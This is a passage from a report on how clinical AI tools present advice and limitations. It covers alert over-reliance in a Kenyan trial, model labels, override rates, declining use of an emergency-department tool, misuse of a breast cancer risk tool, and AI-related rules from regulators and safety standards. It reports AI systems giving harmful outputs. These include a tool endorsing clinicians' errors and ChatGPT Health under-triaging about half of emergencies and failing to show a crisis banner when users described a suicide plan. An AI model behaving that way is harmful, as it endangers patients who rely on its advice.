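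These figures give little support for a general warning on red alerts. Excluding neutral alerts, there were about 22 safe alerts for every unsafe one. If all errors do equal harm, a warning that made clinicians warier of every alert would have to cut over-reliance by about 22 percentage points for each point it added to under-reliance, just to break even. The same arithmetic favours Penda's coaching, despite the flaw in its target. If coaching led clinicians to act on an extra 10% of both safe and unsafe alerts, they would follow about 92 more safe suggestions and four more unsafe ones. This would do net harm only if an unsafe suggestion did more than 20 times as much harm as a safe one did good.

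In the safety review of the earlier version, a panel examined 1,469 visits and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those visits (58%), the advice appeared at least partly in the final record. Only about 22% of beneficial advice had an effect, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. All the clinicians had attended an orientation that covered the tool's limitations, including that it can make errors. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

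Part of this contrast may come from clinicians sticking to their plans. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. In such cases, a clinician who changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful advice. But beneficial advice counted as effective only if it reduced a risk in the original notes, which usually meant changing them. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits, and that alone would make harmful advice look influential and good advice look weak. The tool's endorsement of errors already in the notes also illustrates the danger of showing a model the clinician's opinion first.

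This explanation doesn't apply to the red alerts in the trial. A red alert flags something in the record as a problem, so a clinician who follows it has to change something. The nine unsafe alerts that clinicians followed fully are therefore clearer evidence of over-reliance, although they are few.

Irrelevant advice may be one reason clinicians ignored so much sound advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, cited in the safety review, drew on the views of 42 Penda staff. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit local conditions, for example when it suggested a drug that was unavailable. Nobody could follow such a suggestion, so it might do no direct harm, but it could make the clinician less likely to read the next one.

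### Errors beneath a green tick

The review of red alerts gives a rough measure of over-reliance on wrong alerts, but it did not cover errors that the model missed. The trial's published results do not show how often a green tick appeared over a mistake, or whether clinicians checked less carefully after seeing one, so they do not measure over-reliance on false reassurance.

Korom and colleagues come closer, because the physicians in their study rated records without seeing the colours. The table shows the share of records with an error in each category, by the last colour the model returned for that category.

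| Last colour | History | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were least common under green, more common under yellow and most common under red. Even so, the raters found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments that ended with green. For investigations (the clinician's choice of tests), error rates did not clearly differ by colour.

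These figures combine clinicians who saw the colours with those for whom the software ran silently, so they can't show whether the tick made anyone careless. Researchers could test this directly by taking visits in which the model's first response was green and comparing the final error rates of the two groups. If the tick led people to stop checking, clinicians who saw it would correct fewer of their own mistakes. The test would need to use the first response because some records in the AI group were green at the end only because an alert had prompted a correction.

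Penda's safety reports describe three incidents in the AI group in which the model failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician overlooked, and the third was a child with a wrongly diagnosed ulcer. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. That eases concern about bad advice, but it doesn't show whether the tool falsely reassured clinicians when it missed an error.

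Penda could state some of the tool's limits on the screen without further research. The colours for investigations did not correspond to errors, and Penda could explain this in a short note beside them. The earlier version interpreted "FGC", which clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is not unusual at Nairobi's altitude. If the current version still makes such mistakes, a note could appear whenever an alert depends on an abbreviation or an oxygen reading. If Lee and See are right that disclosing a weakness can protect trust, such notes could also reduce under-reliance. Neither study tested them.

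## Records of tools in use: labels, logs and cases of misuse

Penda's logs showed that a mandatory alert could appear on the screen and change very little. Few other clinical tools have such detailed public records. The available records can show whether information about a tool reached its users (exposure), whether they opened or followed the tool (use) and whether they applied it outside its intended use (misuse). They are much weaker evidence of why users acted as they did. For example, a log can show that a doctor closed a warning after one second, but not whether the doctor had already dealt with the problem, disagreed with the warning or was in a hurry.

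### The Model Facts label

The Model Facts label, a one-page summary of a clinical model, grew out of a question about whether a model developed at Duke University could be put to a second use. The model estimates, on admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay, and the team built it to prompt earlier conversations about palliative care and how intensively to treat. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that during planning someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

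Using a mortality score to decide how intensively to treat patients can be dangerous, because the score partly reflects the care they go on to receive. Sendak and colleagues recall a model from 2015 that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who treated them less intensively because of the low score would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which reports on Duke's mortality model, includes a fact sheet with a warning against using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit treatment.

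Sendak and colleagues then published a sample label for a model that predicts sepsis, laid out like product information for food, drugs and devices. The last column below gives examples of mistakes that each part of the label might prevent.

| Part of the label | What it covers | Mistake it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model, where and in which release | Relying on a label from another hospital |
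| Summary | The model in brief | Confusing it with a similar tool |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the risk score | Thinking it uses information it never receives |
| Validation and performance | Results, including those for local patients | Assuming that results from elsewhere apply |
| Uses and directions | The task and the target population | Using a mortality score to allocate intensive care beds |
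| Warnings | When and how not to use the model | Using it on a ward where nobody has tested it |
| Other information | Links to publications and further details | – |

The sample includes warnings against letting the score assign treatment automatically and against using the model in settings where no one has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Hospital software usually records which ward a patient is on and often whether they have already had sepsis, so it could withhold the score in those cases, as an out-of-scope block.

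Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own label. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 develop it, the model raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are right. The AUC could be the same on both wards. They argue that an AUC gives no practical guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert, although their sample label includes both the AUC and the share of alarms that are right.

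They wrote that the label needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. By comparison, researchers had tested "Drug Facts" boxes, similar summaries of medicines for patients, in several randomised trials.

### Who reads the label, and what they understand

In December 2021, two of the label's creators and a Duke radiologist described what had happened since in *AI Transparency*, published in ACR Bulletin. The creators had designed the label to correct two misunderstandings. The first was that users thought the tools were more powerful than they were. When asked how the sepsis model worked, one user said it read all the clinical notes for signs of sepsis. It used only vital signs, medications, laboratory results and existing illnesses. A user who believed it read the notes might type "confused and clammy" into them and then find a low score reassuring, although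 the model had never received those words.

The second misunderstanding arose after clinicians had used a tool in one role. They began to consider it for others without realising how narrowly its makers had tested it. Relying on a briefing before launch is therefore a problem, because clinicians may think of a new use months later. A statement of intended use on the results screen would at least still be visible then.

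By then every AI tool that the Duke team built came with a label. Some physicians wanted more information than fit on one page, so the team also wrote an instruction manual for its mortality models. *Accelerating health system innovation* shows that Duke was still producing the labels in 2023. Elsewhere, according to the article in ACR Bulletin, most AI products still had neither a label nor a manual. That is an informed impression, now five years old, from people who wanted others to adopt their idea.

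Publishing a label may not be enough to inform people. Sendak and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that public information also has to be accessible, intelligible and assessable, meaning that readers can find, understand and judge it. There is some evidence on whether readers understand these labels. Mingels and colleagues cite a workshop study in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of performance results. In the workshop, 24 people from different professions looked at the documentation for a sepsis model. On average they understood 65% of it, and they blamed jargon, unexplained abbreviations and dense tables for much of what they didn't understand.

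How serious an average of 65% is depends on what people missed. Missing the AUC matters less than missing a warning such as "do not use in intensive care", because a clinician who understands the summary but not the warnings might trust the tool more without knowing any better when to ignore it. The participants were in a workshop without other work to do, so the average would probably be lower on a busy ward.

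It is less clear whether clinicians open such labels. Neither of the two Duke articles on the label gives a figure, although software could easily record how many users open it, when, and for how long. A label that nobody opens can't change decisions, but a high count would be hard to interpret, because people may open the label once out of curiosity or only after something has gone wrong. To find out whether the label improves decisions, a hospital could give it to some wards before others and compare how often clinicians in each group use the tool outside its intended scope.

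Where the label appears also matters, but Sendak and colleagues leave open whether it belongs in the patient record, in the tool itself or in an online registry. They point out that a clinician who receives a text message may not realise that a model sent it, and would then have no reason to look for a label.

### What cleared imaging tools show

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) compiled a database of AI devices that the FDA had cleared to help interpret medical images. They recorded each product's intended use, outputs and any explanation it gave. They found many "triage" devices, large differences in what the products displayed, and explanations that were often limited.

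A triage device typically moves scans it flags as urgent to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its most worrying error is failing to flag an urgent scan. If ten flagged scans jump ahead of a brain bleed that the software missed, and each takes five minutes to read, the patient waits up to 50 minutes longer. An explanation attached to the flagged scans can't help that patient. A line above the queue, such as "Unflagged scans may still be urgent", might help, but it would always be displayed, so radiologists could stop noticing it as easily as they would a disclaimer.

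A radiologist may use one tool that only reorders the queue, another that outlines a suspicious area and a third that gives a percentage. What they learn about interpreting one may not carry over to the next. A standard label could help by explaining what each output means.

The experiments with heat maps give little reason to expect that adding more of them would help doctors reject wrong advice, so "limited explainability" is not necessarily a failing that manufacturers should correct. McNamara and colleagues themselves call for rigorous research into which designs lead to the best outcomes for patients. Their audit covers what manufacturers built but not how radiologists used it, and it dates from November 2023, so it leaves out everything that FDA has cleared since.

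### Override rates

The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, is often the easiest figure to extract from a tool's log. A high rate can be a sign of alert fatigue, but it may also mean that clinicians are rightly dismissing bad alerts.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are right and 700 are wrong. Clinicians in one hospital dismiss exactly the 700 wrong ones. Clinicians in another dismiss 70% of all alerts without reading them, including 210 right ones and 490 wrong ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 70%, but the first has no over-reliance or under-reliance, while the second misses 210 real problems and acts on 210 false alerts.

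To tell the two apart, somebody has to judge the alerts, as the expert panel did in the Kenyan trial. The panel found that most of the red alerts clinicians ignored contained safe advice. A hospital would learn more from rating even a few hundred alerts a year than from an override rate based on millions.

Override rates also leave out advice that nobody sees. If a tool shows its advice only after a click, the first thing to check in the log is whether clinicians open it.

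### An emergency department where doctors stopped clicking

A tool called SHAKED, which combines several large language models, was on trial for four weeks in a busy emergency department. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises them. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. (With a sample that small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could plausibly be as high as 5%.)

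None of this made a measurable difference to patient flow. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster with the tool, but that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

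Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which may explain the hourly effect. Fatigue within a shift does not easily explain a fall over four weeks, though, because doctors start each shift fresh. The novelty may have worn off over those weeks, or doctors may have learned which cases were worth the trouble. The hourly effect could also have other causes. The queue may grow during the day, and doctors late in a shift may be finishing with patients whose main decisions are already made. The log records the hour and the click, which are consistent with all of these explanations.

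Doctors abandoned the tool unevenly. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98). Yesil interprets this as doctors saving the tool for complex decisions, which is roughly what the cost-benefit account of checking predicts.

As the trial illustrates, only people who open a tool see the limitations and confidence scores stated inside it. Doctors who leave it closed can't over-rely on it, but they also miss its good advice. Penda avoided this by running its checks automatically, but this added pop-ups. An emergency department could test whether the benefit justifies the pop-ups by having the tool open automatically on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the decisions doctors make late in the day.

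### A follow-up tool and the choice of treatment

INFLUENCE is a Dutch online tool for women who have had surgery for breast cancer. It estimates the five-year risk that the cancer will return in or near the same breast or that a new one will appear in the other. Dutch guidelines recommend yearly check-ups for five years whatever the woman's risk, and the tool is supposed to help her and her doctor choose a schedule that suits her.

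Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE as an example of misuse, reporting that it was applied to decisions about primary therapy, the patient's first treatment, and that this led to inadequate recommendations. They say this happened in a 2022 scoping review by Zhao and colleagues of web-based tools that support treatment decisions. A scoping review surveys existing tools or literature, so it does not establish that any woman received the wrong treatment. The misuse may have amounted to researchers classing INFLUENCE as a treatment tool. That would still be a failure to set accurate expectations, and a revealing one, since researchers who study such tools have more time to read the documentation than surgeons do.

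The developers' own wording may have contributed. *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases* (2021), the paper on the second version, says the original can "support clinical decision-making". The surrounding text is about follow-up visits, but the phrase on its own could cover almost any clinical decision. In *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (2024), the paper on the third version, Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues state that the model is "explicitly not meant" for treatment decisions, and they repeat this in their conclusion.

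The reason they give is that doctors had not assigned the treatments in the data at random. In an invented example, chemotherapy cuts every woman's risk of recurrence by a third. Among 1,000 high-risk women, 800 receive it and 8% of them have a recurrence, compared with 12% of the other 200. Among 1,000 low-risk women, 200 receive it and 2% of them have a recurrence, compared with 3% of the other 800. Across both groups, 6.8% of the women who had chemotherapy have a recurrence, compared with 4.8% of those who did not. A model that can't fully distinguish high-risk from low-risk women will therefore make chemotherapy look less useful than it is, or even harmful.

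The same model could still predict recurrence well, which is all that follow-up requires. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such problems "causal blind spots" in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, and the asthma patients with pneumonia are another example. An accuracy figure on the screen would not reveal the problem, because accuracy measures how well the tool predicts outcomes under the treatment patients actually received.

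Blocking out-of-scope use would probably have been the most useful measure. The tool could require a date of surgery before giving a result. INFLUENCE 3.0 already comes close, since it requires the type of surgery and, for women who had no drug treatment before surgery, tumour details that a pathologist establishes afterwards. Anyone choosing a first treatment would have to guess these. A yes-or-no question could also exclude women with hereditary breast cancer, for whom the developers did not design the tool.

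A block on the date would not stop a doctor from using the tool after surgery to decide whether to add chemotherapy. The treatment fields make this easy because the user can change an entry and see how the risk estimate changes. A warning beside these fields might help, such as "Changing these entries does not show what a different treatment would do." Unlike a general notice about intended use, it would tell users about the specific mistake when they might make it.

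The developers have also tried presenting the tool as part of the decision it was built for. *Supporting Shared Decision-making About Surveillance After Breast Cancer* describes a patient decision aid that presents the risks as part of a discussion about check-ups after curative treatment. Van Maaren and colleagues report that in a later study of such an aid, patients' knowledge of follow-up improved and their fear of recurrence fell. The study did not report whether the figure was misused, but a woman and her doctor who see it on a page about check-ups are unlikely to mistake it for advice on chemotherapy.

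### A crisis notice that failed to appear

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives health advice to the public. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, it is supposed to display a banner that links to a crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of the tool, which *Nature Medicine* published that February. The test used invented patients on the live product, so it recorded the tool's behavior but not that of real users.

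The researchers wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties and ran each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 exchanges. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race, the patient's insurance and whether somebody played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided beforehand how urgent each scenario was. Dennstädt's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that the tool rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and agreed with the physicians on 93% of routine cases. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) gives a failure rate of 48% for emergencies, but that looks like the share the tool got right.

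Some of the mistakes were visible in the answers. In one asthma scenario, the tool mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. A doctor might have noticed the contradiction, but a frightened patient would be more likely to take the explanation as proof that the tool had considered everything.

The banner appeared reliably when patients expressed vague suicidal thoughts, but usually did not when they described a specific plan and supplied normal laboratory results. The lead researchers called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because a specific plan is a sign of greater danger.

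The plan itself may not have suppressed the banner. In Dennstädt's account, the plan and the laboratory results came together, and the tool's replies concentrated on the results. Medical Brief quotes the lead author on a 27-year-old patient who had already mentioned a method. The banner appeared when this patient described his symptoms alone, which suggests that the laboratory results were at least part of the cause. A fuller test would compare vague and specific statements, each with and without results. The cause matters because a system that misses a plan when medical data is present needs a different fix from one that fails to recognise a plan at all.

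It is unclear whether OpenAI has since corrected the banner. The company replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it continuously updates the model. In May 2026 it added Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that connects users at risk with someone they know. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a person in crisis may find it hard to set up. The feature also adds to the banner rather than correcting it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that changes to ChatGPT in October 2025 cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%, but that was three months before ChatGPT Health existed, so the result does not show that the banner now works. Rerunning the same scenarios on the current version would show whether it does.

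It is also unclear how many people were exposed. Mount Sinai says ChatGPT Health had about 40 million daily users within weeks of its launch, while TechTarget applies the 40 million figure to everyone who uses ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that the product went first to a small group of early users. OpenAI's logs could show how many people described a plan and saw no banner, but not what those people did next.

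Because the banner is an output alert, its absence can mislead in the same way as a green tick. Someone who has seen the banner before may take its absence to mean that their situation is not serious. Providers' existing disclaimers that the system does not replace a medical diagnosis do not address this problem.

Two changes to the screen might have helped. A separate check could trigger the banner by looking only for signs of suicidal intent, without receiving the laboratory results, so that normal results can't outweigh a suicide plan. The screen could also show a crisis link in every conversation. Most users would stop noticing the link, as research on warnings predicts, and it would do less than a well-timed banner to interrupt someone in danger. But anyone looking for help would find it, even if the model failed to detect the danger.

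## What regulators and safety standards require an interface to say

Safety standards and laws govern some of what makers of clinical AI tell their users, mostly for tools that count as medical devices. These rules reflect what committees, regulators and legislators believed would prevent harm, and the evidence behind them varies.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks the ways to control risk. Manufacturers should first try to remove the danger through design. They should then add protective measures, such as alarms, and use "information for safety" (warnings, instructions and sometimes training) for the risks that remain. The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the same order. Tooltips, stated limitations and disclaimers count as information for safety, the lowest rank.

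Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis tool on 200 children a year, but its developers have tested it only on adults. Suppose also that the tool is wrong about 60 of those children, and that clinicians, who see no warning about the lack of testing on children, follow it in 42 of those cases.

| Control | Rank | What the clinician sees for a child | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | The usual result | 42 |
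| Print a limitation | Information for safety | The result, with "Tested on adults only" | 25 |
| Require confirmation | Protective measure | The same warning, which the clinician must accept to see the result | 20 |
| Block the output | Safe design | "No result: patient is under 18" | 0 |

The middle rows use the figures from the earlier four-stage illustration, in which 41% of clinicians act on a warning, or 51% if a pop-up makes all of them notice it. Confirmation ranks above a printed limitation but does only slightly better here, because clinicians still have to understand the message, believe it and act on it.

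The block works only if the software has the patient's age. Staff may not know an unconscious teenager's date of birth, and a tool that analyses photographs may have no record to check. The block also withholds the tool's 140 right answers. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider whether a control creates new risks, and this one could if the staff on duty are worse than the tool at recognising sepsis in children. The best argument for the block is that nobody has tested the tool on children, so the manufacturer doesn't know whether it gets 140 right or 90.

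The ranking comes from long engineering experience. For example, a guard on a saw protects a worker who isn't paying attention, but a warning sign doesn't. In experiments on warnings in AI tools, people often followed bad advice despite a caution, which is consistent with the ranking. But none of these experiments compared blocking an action with stating a limitation, so the size of blocking's advantage in clinical software is unknown.

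Experts have also disagreed about whether warnings reduce risk. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 barred manufacturers from counting information given to users as reducing a risk. The 2019 edition lets them count it but requires them to verify that each control is both present and effective, so a screenshot showing that the interface states a limitation is not enough.

The standard's companion report, ISO/TR 24971, distinguishes information for safety, which tells users what to do or avoid, from disclosure of the risk that remains. "Do not use in patients under 18" is information for safety, while "AI can make mistakes" only discloses a risk. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to present the second statement as a risk control.

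### Testing a warning on its readers

IEC 62366-1, the standard on usability engineering for medical devices, explains how to test whether a warning works. Manufacturers describe the intended users and the place of use, list the mistakes users could make, and identify the situations where those mistakes could cause harm. They test and improve early designs, then run a final evaluation with people like the intended users. If they rely on a warning to control a risk, they must check that users can perceive it, understand it and follow it to use the device correctly.

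Under this standard, a tooltip that users don't read should fail before the product reaches a hospital, but whether it does depends on the test. The standard doesn't set a number of participants, but FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 from each group of users. If 3% of users would make a particular mistake, a test with 15 people has only a 37% chance of revealing it. In experiments, over-reliance is usually far more common than 3%. If 20% of users would follow a wrong output, and each of the 15 sees one, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them follows it.

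Sample size therefore matters less than whether the test includes a wrong output at all. A manufacturer may treat a wrong output as an algorithm fault and a clinician's acceptance of it as correct use, and then no test scenario would cover the two together. BS/AAMI 34971, guidance from 2023 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, lists overtrust among the hazards to consider, which gives manufacturers a reason to include such a scenario. Even then, an evaluation before release can't show whether users will still notice the warning after six months.

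### When FDA treats decision support as a device

In the United States, what a tool shows its users can affect whether FDA regulates it. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. A mammography tool is therefore a device however well it explains its output. FDA says its policies for device software also cover functions intended for patients or caregivers.

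The fourth criterion concerns the interface. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the maker must intend clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation to make a decision about a patient. In practice, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should give clinicians relevant facts about the patient and any other knowns and unknowns they need to judge the recommendation.

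The test concerns what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, so a tool can pass even if clinicians never review anything. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that FDA treats automation bias as a reason for independent review. But the opportunity to review is weak protection against that bias. In the Michigan experiment, biased models misled many clinicians even though they could see each patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

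FDA's January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that, according to Covington, critics accused of adding conditions that are not in the law. The 2022 version did not exempt software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The new version is more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate, although the National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge that. The preference for lists never had much experimental support. When GPT-4 gave radiologists five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, they adopted it in most cases.

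Lawyers read the new guidance differently on software meant to support urgent decisions. AGG states that such software remains a device. The National Law Review found that FDA had removed most of the language saying so but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. FDA now also weighs urgency and the level of automation under the fourth criterion. A maker that concludes its software is exempt doesn't have to ask FDA to confirm it, so the unclear guidance leaves more to the maker's judgement for tools such as sepsis alerts.

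### Labelling for AI devices

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled functions in software that counts as a device. It recommends that labelling explain how the device uses AI, what information the model needs, what its output means, which data the developers used, how well it performs in different groups of patients, and its known limitations. Its sample model card shows one way to present this information, similar to Duke's Model Facts label.

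The draft recommends testing whether users can find and understand the information, but it does not require the information to appear on screen, and FDA counts a manual as labelling. The transparency principles that FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024 address the interface more directly. They encourage makers to provide information when users need it in their work, for example through on-screen text or alerts. Neither document is binding, and neither sets a maximum level of over-reliance on a device.

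### The rule on model information in health records

A separate federal rule required makers of health-record software to offer users model information if the software was certified by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Certification is voluntary, but almost all nonfederal acute care hospitals and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified software, according to a federal report cited in a letter about the rule from the California Department of Justice (2026).

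Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a personal blog post, these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks and its performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses outside the tool's scope. Makers could provide the information "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so it did not have to appear beside the result, and a clinician could use a sepsis score without seeing it.

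In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it, or that it had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. Developers also considered it unfair that the rule applied to them but not to other technology companies with similar products.

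This evidence is weak. The information had been available for less than a year, and the reports came from companies that would save money if the requirement were removed. ONC cited no count of how often users opened the information, although the same notice gives usage counts for another function, reporting that customers of one large vendor had reconciled 66 million medications. The absence of published evidence could mean that nobody read the information or that nobody checked whether anyone had.

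In its case for introducing the rule, ONC estimated that it would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, assuming that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate models. The office later called its underlying assumption about the value of the information incorrect in the Federal Register notice, but it had no study to support either the assumption or its rejection.

ONC made the removal final in October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. According to Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, it dropped 14 and revised seven. The revised criterion on decision support no longer includes the source attributes or requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic's (2026) *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to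 Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* puts the expected saving from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement still applies for a few more weeks.

Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the regulatory gap when it argues that only the federal rule against discrimination will remain for the many tools in health records that fall outside FDA's review. A maker can stay outside that review only by meeting the fourth criterion, so it still has a reason to show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. But nobody routinely checks whether makers do this, and the criterion does not require a fixed list of facts.

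### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit duty on automation bias. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 9 ranks ways to reduce risk in the same order as ISO 14971, with design first, protective measures second and information last.

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also cover foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, such as using an adult sepsis tool on a child. But they are addressed to the "deployer", which in a hospital is usually the institution, so a provider could meet this duty with a digital manual that the clinician on duty has never opened.

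Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

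Making users aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on judging a language model's output, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. An interface that reminds users about automation bias could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14 without reducing the bias. Because the article also requires oversight to be effective, a provider could interpret the duty more broadly and test whether clinicians override wrong outputs. Regulators and courts have not settled which reading is right.

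These AI Act duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for emergency patient triage. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings, and generally allows them to do so in the instructions for use.

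### On the screen or in a manual

Most of these rules specify what users should be able to find out and leave the place to the maker.

| Rule or standard | Where the information may go | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Screen, label or manual | Voluntary, but makers widely use it to show compliance |
| IEC 62366-1 | Anywhere, if tests show that users perceive and understand it | Same |
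| FDA on decision support | Software or labelling for general facts; the output itself for gaps in the patient's data | Final guidance, not binding |
| FDA on AI-enabled devices | Labelling, including a manual | Draft of January 2025, not binding |
| ONC's source attributes | Screen, a deeper menu or a link | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Label or instructions for use | In force |
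| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use, digital or otherwise | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Interface, or measures the hospital carries out | Same |

FDA's advice on missing or corrupted data comes closest to the selective cue that theory favours, because the interface would show a message about one patient next to that patient's result. A manual can include a table of accuracy by age group, but it can't provide this kind of patient-specific message.

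### Who has to do the judging

Supporters of disclosure argue that buyers and users can't judge a tool they know nothing about. The California Department of Justice began questioning hospitals about commercial algorithms in 2022. Many hospitals said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and that vendors kept important details of their models secret.

In one of its examples, a widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A doctor could not have seen this from one patient's score. But a hospital that read "Output: predicted cost" on a label before buying the tool would at least have had a reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of need.

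The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. Like the Geneva workshops, the survey measures what people value rather than what they read. Respondents also included technology companies and academics. Given evidence that model cards are hard to use, the department favors improving them over dropping them.

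Critics object that disclosure can move responsibility to clinicians without changing what they do. If a tool harms a child, its maker can point to the line "Tested on adults only", even if that line was three clicks away and nobody on the ward had read it. IEC 62366-1 partly supports this defence, because it treats a user's conscious disregard of safety information as abnormal use that the manufacturer can't reasonably control through the interface. But under the same standard, a clinician who never noticed the line did not consciously disregard it, and the manufacturer should have tested whether people would notice it.

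The same objection applies to FDA's fourth criterion. A tool can be exempt from device regulation partly because the clinician is supposed to make the decision. If the clinician in practice accepts whatever the tool recommends, neither the regulator nor the clinician has checked the advice.

Nonalgorithmic expects, however, that removing disclosure will leave the checking to hospitals rather than makers, and that hospitals will have to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and monitor each tool themselves. The California Department of Justice points out that hospitals still have a federal duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and that this is harder without a list of inputs. Small rural hospitals may have no staff to do either task, though large teaching hospitals may manage both.

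Much of the disagreement is about who is supposed to read the information. ONC's reasons for the removal mainly concerned clinicians reading it during care. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. These teams can do more about a limitation than clinicians at the bedside can. A committee that reads once that nobody has tested the sepsis tool on children can have it switched off for them, while different clinicians would have to notice and act on the same line for each of the 200 children.

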